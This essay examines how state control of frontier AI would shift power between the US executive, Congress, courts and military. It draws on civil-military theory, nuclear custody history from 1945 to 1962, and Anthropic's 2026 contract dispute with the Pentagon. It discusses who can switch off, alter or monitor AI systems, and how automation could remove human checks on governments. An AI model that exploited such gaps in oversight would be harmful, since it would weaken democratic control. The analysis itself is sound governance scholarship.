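# How government control of a frontier AI system would shift power between the executive, the military and other political actors

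## What state control of an AI system means, and what limits a leader's power today

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In the United States, private companies build and own these systems, and the government is mainly a customer and regulator of those companies. State control of a system means that a government can decide how people use it, how engineers change it and when to retire it. A government can gain that control by contract, by legal compulsion, by buying shares in the company or by owning the system.

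State control of a frontier AI system would affect relations within the state as well as between the state and AI companies. The executive, meaning the head of government and the departments and agencies they direct, would gain a tool for work that now takes large staffs, such as analysing intelligence, writing software and drafting plans. Legislators, judges, civil servants and military officers can all slow or stop an executive in some ways, several of which exist only because the executive needs people to carry out its decisions. How much AI would change this depends on how much control the government has over the system and on what limits a leader today.

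### Degrees of state control

Physically, a frontier system is a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, that runs on specialised chips in data centres. Different parties can hold the power to stop the system, change its behaviour and keep its records. Whoever controls the chips can stop it. A party that holds the weights and has engineers able to train them further can change its behaviour. Logs of what users asked and what the system answered or did stay with whoever runs the servers, unless a contract sends them elsewhere.

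The weakest form of control is bought access, in which an agency pays for accounts, sends requests to the company's servers and accepts much the same terms as other large customers. Negotiated contract terms can give the government more control. It may ask for a separate copy of the system on its own secure network, or for an "any lawful use" term, under which only the law limits how it uses the system. The company may ask for a usage restriction, which forbids certain uses, and either side can decline to sign.

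Under legal compulsion, the state does not need the company's consent. Congress can require licences or reports, and a president can act under existing statutes such as the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry towards national defence. The company still runs the system and can challenge an order in court. Shareholding gives the state a role in the company's own governance. A minority stake carries votes, a "golden share" carries a veto over chosen decisions, and a majority stake carries the power to pick directors, which the US government had at General Motors after 2009. With government-owned computing, the state owns the data centre, but the company may keep the weights. Under full ownership, the state owns the weights and chips and employs the engineers.

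| Degree of control | Who can switch the system off | Who can change it | Who can read its records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying access | The company; the agency can only stop using it | The company | The company, within its privacy terms; the agency sees its own requests |
| Contract terms | Either side, as the contract provides | The company, subject to any notice or approval in the contract | Whichever side the contract names; on a secure government network, usually the agency |
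| Legal compulsion | The company, or officials by an order that a statute allows | The company, under orders from officials where a statute allows them | The company, and officials who make a lawful demand |
| Shareholding | The company's managers, under a board that the state may influence or appoint | The same managers | The same managers; a shareholder has no automatic right to users' logs |
| Government-owned computing | The government, by cutting power or access | Whoever holds the weights, which may still be the company | The government |
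| Full ownership | The government | The government | The government, and outsiders where a law or a court admits them |

The table is ordered by legal form, which does not always match practical power. An agency that holds a copy of the weights on a sealed network, even if only under a contract, has more immediate control of the system than a government that owns a tenth of the company's shares. The last row also refers only to "government", when the politically important detail is which officials have the passwords. If a department runs the system, a president who wants a change may only need to give an instruction, but if a company runs it, the president must persuade or compel an outsider with its own lawyers, and the dispute may become public.

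Some analysts expect the American government to move up this scale in small steps. They call the process soft nationalization, meaning growing government control of private AI companies by means short of full ownership. Their reasons are that several of the companies or their parents have market values above a trillion dollars, that a takeover would bring years of litigation and might slow the research the state wants, and that narrower measures could meet most security concerns. For example, officials could station inspectors in the laboratories, require security clearances for engineers or insist on approving large training runs. The term fits better once officials can direct what a company builds or how people use its products, since private airlines also face inspections and licensing but are not considered nationalized.

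### Three shifts of power

*A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security*, from the US Air Force's Air University, describes American government as a nested delegation, in which the public gives the government authority to govern and the government gives the military authority to provide security by force. State control of AI can shift power at several points in that structure, and people who argue about it often have different shifts in mind.

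Power can shift from the legislature and the courts to the executive. A president may take over a decision that Congress used to make by statute. An agency may also use an AI system in secret, so legislators don't know to ask about it and people it injures don't know to sue.

Power can also shift between political leaders and military officers. *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (Brooks, 2020) gives the example of the 2009 Afghanistan strategy review, when General Stanley McChrystal and other commanders pressed for more troops and seemed to underplay the political limits on the campaign. They also appealed to allies in Congress and the press, which looked to many observers like an attempt to restrict President Obama's options. A president with an AI system that could produce independent military estimates would depend less on commanders' advice. But if only the officers understood the system,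 they would gain power instead.

Finally, power can pass from many officials to a few without any change in legal authority. Suppose a department replaces 400 analysts with one system that 12 people administer. The secretary, Congress and the generals have the same powers as before, but the department has 388 fewer people who could object, delay or go to an investigator.

These shifts need not happen together. Civilian control means that lawful political authorities, not officers, decide on the use of force. In the United States, those authorities include Congress. A president who uses AI to overrule the generals may seem to strengthen civilian control, but using the same system to get around an act of Congress weakens it, even though the officers are more obedient than before.

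### Why leaders depend on people

Leaders depend on other people to collect taxes, guard the border and arrest opponents, and those people can refuse, delay, resign or carry out orders badly. Depending on an army is also dangerous for the leader, because an army able to protect a ruler can also remove him. If he keeps it weak for his own safety, he is exposed to his other enemies. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which coups made up more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

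McMahon and Slantchev think the usual statement of the dilemma leaves something out: a general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies. In their model a ruler gives military resources *m* to a general of competence *θ*, and her own defences count as 1. A coup succeeds with probability *θm*/(*θm* + 1). An outside threat of size *T* then arrives, and the general defeats it with probability *θm*/(*θm* + *T*). A loyal general who survives enjoys *b*, his share of the existing order. A successful usurper who survives enjoys 1, and attempting the coup costs *c* in any case. Comparing the two payoffs, the general does at least as well by staying loyal when

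*c* ≥ [*θm*/(*θm* + *T*)] × [*θm*/(*θm* + 1) − *b*].

As an invented example, let *θ* = 1, *m* = 4, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.2. Against a small threat, *T* = 1, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which exceeds the cost, so the general does better by staging a coup. Against a large threat, *T* = 8, it falls to about 0.17, which is below the cost, so he does better by staying loyal. A large threat that both the ruler and the general can see therefore makes the army safer for the ruler. She is at risk when the general knows more than she does and she equips him for a large threat that he knows to be small.

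The model is deliberately simple, with one ruler and one general. It describes incentives but doesn't estimate how often armies act on them. McMahon and Slantchev find that the dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate of the threat approaches the military's own. This suggests that an AI system that gave a ruler good independent intelligence would weaken the dilemma by narrowing that gap, for an autocrat as much as for an elected president.

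Established democracies seldom have to worry about coups, and no military coup has ever interrupted civilian government in the United States (Maurer, *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, 2025). Civil-military relations are the division of authority between political leaders and the armed forces, and the means by which each influences the other. In the United States, the usual concern is whose judgement prevails from day to day. Samuel Huntington gave the classic answer in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Under "objective control", civilians decide when and for what purpose to use force, and officers plan and conduct the operations. Officers stay out of politics, and in return civilians leave them wide autonomy within their own field. Huntington believed this bargain would keep the military politically weak without making it worse at fighting.

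Generations of American officers have learned this doctrine, but it has drawn serious objections. *Agency Theory*, an essay on civil-military relations in Africa, suggests that Huntington's reasoning may be circular, because he explained civilian control by military professionalism and then defined a professional officer partly by willingness to obey civilians. The reasoning avoids this problem only if autonomy works as a reward for obedience. Brooks doubts that anyone can separate political from military matters as cleanly as Huntington required. She also warns that autonomy can turn into a lack of oversight, and cites the freedom that President Trump gave commanders during his first term while the public learned less about their operations. An AI system that selects targets would be hard to classify under Huntington's division, because its settings could count as an operational detail for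 officers to decide or as policy for civilians to decide.

Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) relies less on the officer's character. It uses the principal-agent model from economics, with civilians as the principal, who wants something done, and officers as the agent, who does it and usually knows more about the work. Officers are "working" when they do what civilians want and "shirking" when they pursue something else, however energetically. One common way to shirk is to exaggerate the cost of an operation they would like to avoid. In choosing whether to work or shirk, officers weigh how far their preferences differ from the civilians' and whether civilians will notice and punish them. Civilians decide how closely to watch. They can screen candidates for promotion, rely on "fire alarms" such as journalists and think tanks, or use "police patrols", Feaver's term for audits, hearings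 and compulsory reports. Punishments range from budget cuts to forced retirement and court-martial.

When orders and reports pass through an AI system, whoever reads its logs can easily detect shirking. But an American officer has more than one civilian principal. If the president's staff can read the logs and congressional committees cannot, the president can supervise officers more closely, while Congress still has to call witnesses and wait for reports.

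Feaver held that civilians in a democracy have "the right to be wrong," so officers may argue hard against a foolish order but should then carry it out. Maurer, a law professor and retired army lawyer, examines the hardest case for this rule, in which a president orders troops to use force at home and the order appears lawful, but a general believes it will violate citizens' constitutional rights. Obeying may make the general an accomplice, but refusing damages civilian control, which the Constitution also protects. Maurer finds no clear answer in theory or law, and proposes that Congress write a narrow "safe harbor" for such refusals.

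*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a wider version of the argument from dependence. Governments, even totalitarian ones, hold power through police, intelligence services and armed forces. While people staff these security forces, they restrain the government in two ways. A government that badly mistreats its security forces, or the part of the population they are recruited from, risks a revolt, or risks that the forces will stand aside while others revolt. Members of the forces can also refuse particular orders, alone or as an organisation. Automation would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance would help governments stop protests before they grew. The paper compares this to oil-rich states that live on export revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and so have less need to listen to them.

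Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on political history and reasoning about incentives. They do not measure how often refusals have stopped a government. Human security forces have taken part in many atrocities, so their presence limits a ruler only to some extent, and in the worst cases very little. The argument also concerns whether AI replaces people more than who owns it. An executive that owns a frontier AI system but still needs soldiers and clerks must keep their cooperation.

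### Formal limits in the United States

American law adds limits that do not depend on anyone's willingness to revolt:

- Only Congress can authorise spending from the Treasury, and the Constitution forbids it to fund an army for more than two years at a time. It can refuse to pay for an AI system or attach conditions to the money.
- Congress can pass statutes that forbid a use of AI or require a human decision. An existing example of such a limit is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which bars the army from enforcing domestic law without authority from the Constitution or Congress. The Insurrection Act supplies that authority in emergencies, and the president largely judges whether an emergency exists.
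- Courts can block unlawful acts, once someone with a direct injury brings a case.
- Inspectors general audit and investigate departments from within and report both to the department's head and to Congress. The president can remove them.
- Military officers swear to support and defend the Constitution. Their oath, unlike that of enlisted personnel, contains no promise to obey the president.

Maurer considers several of these limits weak against a determined president. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents immunity from prosecution for most official acts, and judges rarely question a president's claim that the facts justify an emergency power. If a president also doesn't care about impeachment or reputation, Maurer argues, the remaining check is the officials who have to carry out the orders. He may underrate Congress's power over money. His argument relies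 heavily on the duty to refuse an unlawful order, which is narrower than many people suppose.

Military law presumes that orders are lawful. According to an article in Lawfare, a subordinate who disobeys an order does so at his own risk, and cannot refuse a lawful order on grounds of conscience or religion. The presumption does not cover a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime, according to the court-martial rules quoted in the Military Law Task Force's *Illegal Orders FAQ* (2025). Service members must refuse such an order, and one who obeys it can be tried for the resulting crime. The defence of superior orders fails if the accused knew that the order was unlawful, or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known, according to another Lawfare article.

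Most hard cases involve orders that are not patently illegal. According to another Lawfare article, military law does not define an unlawful order exactly and sets no criminal penalty for merely failing to disobey one. Ghiotto (2025), in *(Un)lawful Orders*, argues that service members lack the tools to tell lawful orders from unlawful ones. His test case, taken from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in the immunity decision, is a president who orders a Navy SEAL team to kill a political rival. Even then, the president could claim constitutional or statutory authority, which would make the order look lawful to the people who receive it. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior officer, told congressional investigators in 2021 that the military carries out lawful orders and that "therein lie some judgment calls".

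Some officers resign instead of refusing an order. According to the Bloomberg Government opinion column *Trump Has It Wrong*, a senior commander responsible for US attacks on alleged drug smugglers in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific stepped down, apparently because he was uncomfortable with his orders, and the command's senior lawyer doubted that the attacks were lawful. An officer who resigns doesn't have to settle the legal question, but a successor can receive the same order. The duty to refuse unlawful orders applies only to people, so software that takes over a soldier's task has no such duty.

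### The steel seizure case

American courts most often judge the president's own authority using a framework from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills before a strike could close them. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. The framework comes from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which has become more influential than the majority's and sorts presidential acts by their relation to the will of Congress.

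Suppose a president orders a company to hand over the weights of its frontier AI system to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. If a statute authorises such transfers, presidential power is at its greatest, because the president has both the powers of the office and whatever Congress can delegate. The company could still demand compensation for its property. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the order falls into what Justice Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the result depends more on circumstances than on settled rules. If Congress has forbidden such transfers, presidential power is at its lowest, and the order is valid only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond the reach of Congress.

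Jackson placed Truman's seizure in the lowest category because Congress had already set out other procedures for taking property and Truman had not followed them. A lawsuit over AI would probably depend on whether some old, broadly worded statute counts as authorisation, which a court would have to decide before it could apply Jackson's categories.

The steel case took less than two months from seizure to judgment, and Truman returned the mills on the day of the ruling. The case moved quickly partly because Truman had acted in public, against owners with money and lawyers. If the state already owned an AI system, no company could bring such a suit. A challenge would have to come from Congress or from someone harmed by the system's use, who would first need to find out about it.

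## The atomic bomb, 1945–1962: who controlled a state monopoly

The atomic bomb had no private owners who could take the president to court, as the owners in the steel case did. The US Army built the first bombs in the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme that relied on industrial contractors. From 1946 the law made the government the only owner of the weapons, the material inside them and the plants that produced it. This is the closest American precedent for full state ownership of a frontier AI system, and people who want the government to build advanced AI itself often call for a new "Manhattan Project". Between 1945 and 1962 the main arguments were about which part of the government would hold the bombs and who could order their use.

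### The May–Johnson and McMahon bills

The May–Johnson bill, which the army had helped to draft, came before Congress in October 1945, two months after Hiroshima. It would have put atomic energy under a part-time board. Active military officers could have sat on the board and served as its full-time administrator and deputy administrator, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). The bill also proposed prison terms of up to ten years for breaches of secrecy (Garisto, *Introduction of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, 2021).

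President Truman at first urged Congress to pass the bill quickly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified in its favour, as did two of the government's senior scientific advisers. They argued that the new commission needed sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Many of the project's own scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, campaigned against the bill. Congress, and eventually Truman, came to think it gave the military too much power.

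Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put five full-time civilian commissioners chosen by the president in charge of the new agency. Both bills created a government monopoly and differed mainly over who would run it. Under McMahon's bill, military officers lost the chance to lead the agency. The scientists were less successful on secrecy. McMahon's first draft had stressed open research, but late amendments allowed courts to impose the death penalty for passing on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States, a far heavier sentence than any in the bill the scientists had defeated.

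### What the 1946 Act gave to whom

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the new Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissionable material, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can release energy in a nuclear chain reaction. It also owned every plant that could make enough of this material for a bomb, though companies could run the plants under contract. The Act revoked patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or weapons, and promised to compensate the holders.

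The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent. He could remove one for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Act gave him no general power to dismiss one over policy.

The armed forces got a Military Liaison Committee, with members from the War and Navy departments. The Commission had to inform and consult this committee on all military matters, including the manufacture and storage of bombs. The committee could not veto the Commission's actions, but it could complain about them to the secretaries of war and the navy. Either secretary could take the complaint to the president, whose decision was final.

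Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. Every bill on atomic energy went to this committee, which could subpoena witnesses and hire its own experts. The Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", which gave it a legal right to receive information that most congressional committees have to request.

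The president decided each year how much fissionable material the Commission would produce and whether it could make weapons. He could also order it to hand weapons over to the military for whatever use he thought national defence required. According to the entry on the *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on the history website President and the Bomb, the clause granting this second power concerns custody, meaning who physically holds the weapons, and the Act contains no rule about who may order their use. People nonetheless often cite the clause as the legal basis for the president's power to order a nuclear attack.

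In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress wrote detailed rules about ownership, patents and secrets, but none about using the weapons. The president gained the most from the Act. He had the final say in disputes between the Atomic Energy Commission and the armed forces, and only he could order a bomb transferred from one to the other.

### Truman's refusal in 1948

At the end of 1946 Truman transferred the existing bombs from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission. The following April its chairman, David Lilienthal, told him the number of bombs aloud, because the written report left it blank for secrecy. Truman was shocked by how few there were. According to the Department of Defense, the stockpile held about 13 bombs, none of them assembled.

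The armed forces soon asked for the bombs back. In November 1947 the general who chaired the Military Liaison Committee wrote to Lilienthal that the services could not be ready to use the weapons unless they had custody of them. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the weapons were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. In 1948 General Kenneth Nichols made the military's case on principle, arguing for unity of command, with one clear line of authority from the president to the units that would fight. He warned that if two organisations shared control of a weapon, someone might fail to act simply because of confusion.

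The decisive meeting took place at the White House on 21 July 1948, four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. *The Most Awful Responsibility*, by the nuclear weapons historian Wellerstein (2025), describes how Secretary of Defense James Forrestal formally asked for the whole stockpile. Forrestal argued that divided control invited mistakes in a surprise attack, that crews needed to handle a weapon before they used it, and that the services could store the bombs closer to where they would need them. He also expected military experience to improve later designs. Lilienthal answered that the choice was more about civilian control and national policy than technical skill.

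The air force secretary, Stuart Symington, then compared the bomb to goods that a manufacturer improves by listening to its salesmen. Truman, unimpressed, replied, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon," explaining that it killed women, children and unarmed people.

That exchange comes from the diary of Lilienthal, who was a party to the dispute. *Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), a separate and drier memorandum of the meeting, matches the diary on the main point. It records Truman's remark that the responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep it. Three days later he announced, in a statement reproduced by the Truman Library, that custody of atomic weapons was a proper function of "the civil authorities". He may not have meant this to be permanent. According to Forrestal, Truman told him that they might revisit the question after the autumn elections.

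Truman gained from a divided chain of command, although Nichols had assumed that a president gains from a short, undivided one. Nobody could drop a bomb unless the Commission handed it over and the air force delivered it, and only the president could order both to act. The Commission kept its stockpile because its interests matched Truman's.

The Commission's physical control of the weapons was weaker than its legal authority over them. By 1950 it had 11 employees at a storage site called Baker, working alongside about 500 military personnel, according to the Department of Defense. Soldiers guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons under the Commission's supervision. The 11 civilians could hardly have stopped the soldiers from taking the weapons, so civilian custody at Baker depended on the soldiers' willingness to obey the law.

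### The transfers of the 1950s

Bombs of this period had a removable nuclear capsule, which crews could store separately from the casing and conventional explosives and insert shortly before use. After the Korean War began in 1950, Truman allowed the military to keep the non-nuclear parts in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, while the Commission kept the capsules in the United States.

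In April 1951 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked Truman for a small number of complete weapons. Lilienthal's successor, Gordon Dean, found out and telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided to approve the request by the time he saw Dean. Nine weapons went to Guam in the custody of the air force's chief of staff, who acted as the president's personal representative. Truman never transferred any more, but the Commission had learned that he could overrule it without consulting it.

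In September 1952 President Truman approved the *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons*. The Department of Defense would hold all weapons abroad, and as many at home as it needed for "operational flexibility and military readiness". The Atomic Energy Commission would keep the rest. President Eisenhower applied these terms in the military's favour. In June 1953 he allowed the military to send nuclear capsules to many of the sites that already held the weapons' other parts, and by 1959 the department had full custody of all weapons at the services' own storage sites. When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the military held about 90 per cent of a stockpile of more than 18,000 weapons.

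*Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from President and the Bomb, gives two reasons for the transfers. Engineers developed weapons with the nuclear material sealed inside, so the Commission could no longer store the nuclear capsules separately. Officials also feared that a surprise attack would leave no time to move bombs from one agency to another.

Eisenhower transferred nearly all of the weapons from the Commission to the military. He did not need a new law, because the 1946 Act already let a president deliver weapons to the armed forces in whatever quantity he thought necessary. Congress had made civilian custody the normal arrangement, and Truman had used his discretion under the same clause to maintain it.

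### How the president came to hold sole authority

Once officers held the bombs, the rule about who could order their use became more important. Under American policy, only the president can authorise a nuclear attack. The president can consult advisers or delegate the power, but no other official, including the secretary of defense, holds a formal veto.

The rule did not come from the decision to bomb Hiroshima. Groves wrote the order for the attacks, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, approved it. Truman gave no written approval, and Groves later called the president's part "one of noninterference". A wartime agreement also required Britain's consent.

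Truman took direct control of the bomb's use on 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves reported that another bomb could be ready to drop in about a week. The army chief of staff, George Marshall, replied that nobody could release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop, because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

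For the next three years, the president's authority over the use of atomic bombs remained an assumption with no formal policy behind it. In early 1946 an air force general wrote that the decision to use them would "probably" be the president's. In May 1948 the army secretary, Kenneth Royall, asked the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior foreign and defence officials, to settle the matter. He thought the Joint Chiefs might be able to order an attack on their own. NSC-30, the council's response, which Truman tacitly approved that September, left the decision to the president.

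In November 1950 the White House told reporters that "by law" only the president could authorise use of the bomb. No such law existed; the policy rested on presidential directives, and its defenders only later cited the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The 1952 agreement added that the order would go from the president to the secretary of defense. It also assumed that the president would want advice from the secretary of state, the secretary of defense and the Commission's chairman before using the bomb, but he did not need their consent.

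Truman gave the president sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons so that military officers could not make the decision. This strengthened civilian control over the military, but it did not strengthen Congress, the other civilian authority over the use of force, which never voted on the arrangement. Nuclear weapons could also be controlled by a group, as in the Soviet Union, where the Politburo, a committee, held the power to authorise their use.

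### Eisenhower's advance authorisations

A rule that only the president could authorise nuclear use would fail if he were dead or out of reach, so Eisenhower gave some commanders permission in advance, a practice known as predelegation. The National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy* (1956) provided for such permission and left the decision to the president. Eisenhower had already approved the use of nuclear weapons for air defence over American territory. He authorised wider guidelines in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions for commanders in late 1959.

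*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes instructions that authorised some officers to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach the president or if communications had failed. These officers included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Their authority lasted only until they could speak to the president or his lawful successor.

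The qualifying attacks included a nuclear strike on the United States and a major assault on large American forces abroad. For forces abroad, the instructions did not clearly distinguish a nuclear attack from a conventional one. If Soviet tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons before the Soviets did, without asking anyone.

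Eisenhower knew this was dangerous. He objected to a draft that seemed to give power to a "local commander", and he repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody could assume the authority by accident. He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to no one else. In principal-agent terms, Eisenhower could not supervise an officer who would act only when the president was unreachable, so he had to rely on choosing trustworthy commanders and giving them precise orders.

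Predelegation gave officers more power than custody had, because they now held a conditional right to use the weapons as well as possession of them. Formally, the president remained the source of all authority. Secrecy also weakened outside checks, since for more than twenty years the public did not know who could start a nuclear war and so could not debate it. Historians first mentioned the instructions in print in the early 1980s, and documentary proof came only with the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Papers released that year suggested that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson had continued the policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

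### The coded locks of 1962

By 1960 the United States had also placed nuclear weapons with allied forces in NATO. American law required American custody, and in principle an American officer controlled access to each weapon. Joint Committee members inspected 15 sites in 8 countries from Britain to Turkey, and the committee called the custody system "fictional", according to records published by the National Security Archive. In its view, allies and Americans possessed the weapons jointly in practice. The committee also complained that the Defense Department had failed to give it information that the law required.

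Chet Holifield, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, recalled at a hearing that the committee had asked two weapons scientists in 1960 to study electronic locks for nuclear weapons and had recommended such locks to the president. Kennedy and his national security adviser stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way.

In June 1962, Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had said that a lock might stop a single deranged person, meet the legal requirement for American control, prevent unauthorised use by troops in a crisis, or make a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner thought the available equipment would help greatly against a deranged individual and deter unauthorised use by troops.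 Making a stolen weapon useless would require further development, so that the weapon destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

Most aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles would have an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon from working until someone entered a numerical code. Some bombs would have a simpler combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Crews would keep the arming plugs for short-range missiles and artillery shells in special safes. Kennedy chose the widest of the five plans Wiesner offered, and the government asked Congress for $23.3 million. The Joint Committee then worried that the government might install the devices everywhere before anyone had tested them in service.

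A lock gives control to whoever has the code. Wiesner pointed out that the codes could be held at any level of command, even by the American officer beside the weapon, which would restore the old arrangement. If Washington kept them, the president took back some of the practical control that officers had gained in the 1950s. The locks could stop a sergeant or a general from firing without the president's approval, but they could not stop a president who wanted to fire. Congress had helped to introduce locks that increased the president's control over the military but not its own.

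### Did the bomb enlarge the presidency?

Garry Wills, an American historian, argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the bomb changed the presidency as a whole. The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion while only a handful of members of Congress knew its purpose, and Wills thinks the executive learned from this that it could run an enormous project in secret. After the war, officials built a system of classification, security clearances and intelligence agencies that extended far beyond nuclear weapons. Because presidents might have to launch missiles within minutes, they had to be ready for war at all times. In Wills's view, Americans got used to presidents acting alone under this permanent emergency, and came to accept it in other matters, including conventional wars and covert operations.

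Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor, makes a more explicitly constitutional argument in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, which forces a large assembly to debate the reasons in public. Scarry also argues, unusually, that the Second Amendment right to bear arms spreads military power across the population, so that a government cannot fight without many people's cooperation. In her view, nuclear weapons remove both restraints, because one person can give the order and a few crews can carry it out. She concludes that they are incompatible with democratic government and that the United States should dismantle them.

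Scarry's point about soldiers resembles Kulveit and colleagues' argument that the need for human forces restrains governments. The bomb is a historical example of a weapon that greatly reduced this need. Congress has not declared war since 1942, which fits her account and Wills's, although it has authorised several wars since then without declaring them.

But presidential power was growing long before 1945. Abraham Lincoln blockaded southern ports and enlarged the army in 1861 while Congress was out of session. Later presidents sent marines to Caribbean countries without a declaration of war, and Franklin Roosevelt greatly expanded the executive branch during the Depression and the Second World War. Arthur Schlesinger's *The Imperial Presidency* (1973) traces this growth back to the founding of the republic. Korea, the first large undeclared war of the nuclear age, was fought with conventional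 forces. A large peacetime army made such a war possible at short notice, and a president could have had that army without the bomb. The steel case also counts against Wills, because Truman lost it during that war.

Defenders of the constitutional system can also point to the Joint Committee, one of the strongest committees Congress has ever created. It found a weakness in the military's arrangements and proposed a technical remedy, which the president adopted. James Ramey, a committee official, gives another example of its influence in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*. In February 1960 the committee held a closed session on custody. A well-informed newspaper story appeared the next morning, and Eisenhower discussed the issue that same day.

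The committee was a better check on the Commission and the Pentagon than on the president, and it never had a vote on the use of a nuclear weapon. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Congress pressed for more weapons. The committee's privileged access also left other legislators dependent on its 18 members. Papers at the Ford Library show that in 1974 Congress passed a bill requiring the committee's members to report on nuclear matters to their own chambers every year. Congress abolished the committee three years later.

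Wills and Scarry's claim about nuclear war itself is therefore well supported. The president gained a power that no earlier president had, and Congress lost any practical chance to decide first. Their claim about the presidency in general is harder to establish, because the bomb, the Cold War and the large standing army arrived within a few years of one another and historians cannot easily separate their effects.

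### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear weapons have few uses, and no president has used one in war since 1945. They are almost worthless in domestic politics because a president cannot use them to search an opponent's messages, pick out disloyal civil servants or draft a regulation. Officials could use a frontier AI system for all of these tasks every day, and most individual uses would be too small to attract attention. The rules for nuclear weapons reserve the decision to use them for the president. No president could personally approve millions of requests to an AI system, so power would lie with the people who set its general permissions and read its records.

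The bomb was also easier to keep track of. It was a physical object at a guarded site, where members of Congress could go and count what was there. Someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so finding the file where it belongs does not show that nobody else has it. A coded lock on a bomb had to control only one act, whereas an AI system would need different permissions for different tasks, and the people running it could change those permissions.

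The largest difference between the atomic bomb and frontier AI is who built the technology. In 1946 the government already owned the bombs and most of the plants, so Congress could declare a monopoly without taking a profitable business from anyone. The contractors who ran the government's plants at Oak Ridge did not own the bombs, so they had no ownership right to limit their use. Private companies built today's frontier AI systems and sell them worldwide. Truman could settle the custody dispute in three days because both sides worked for him. An AI company does not work for the president, so a president could not settle a dispute with it the same way.

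## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2025–2026: who sets limits on military use

In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, refused to drop two limits on how the Department of War could use them. President Trump could not simply order the company to agree. He told federal agencies to stop using its products, the department tried to cut it off from military contractors, and Anthropic sued. One federal court has since ruled for the company and another for the government, on largely the same facts but under different statutes.

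### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that three other American AI companies got contracts of the same size that month.

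Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that select and attack people without a human decision.

Only the contract imposed these limits. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude Gov to do. A monitor in the system scored each request for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

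In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put an equivalent term, "any lawful use", into every contract for AI services.

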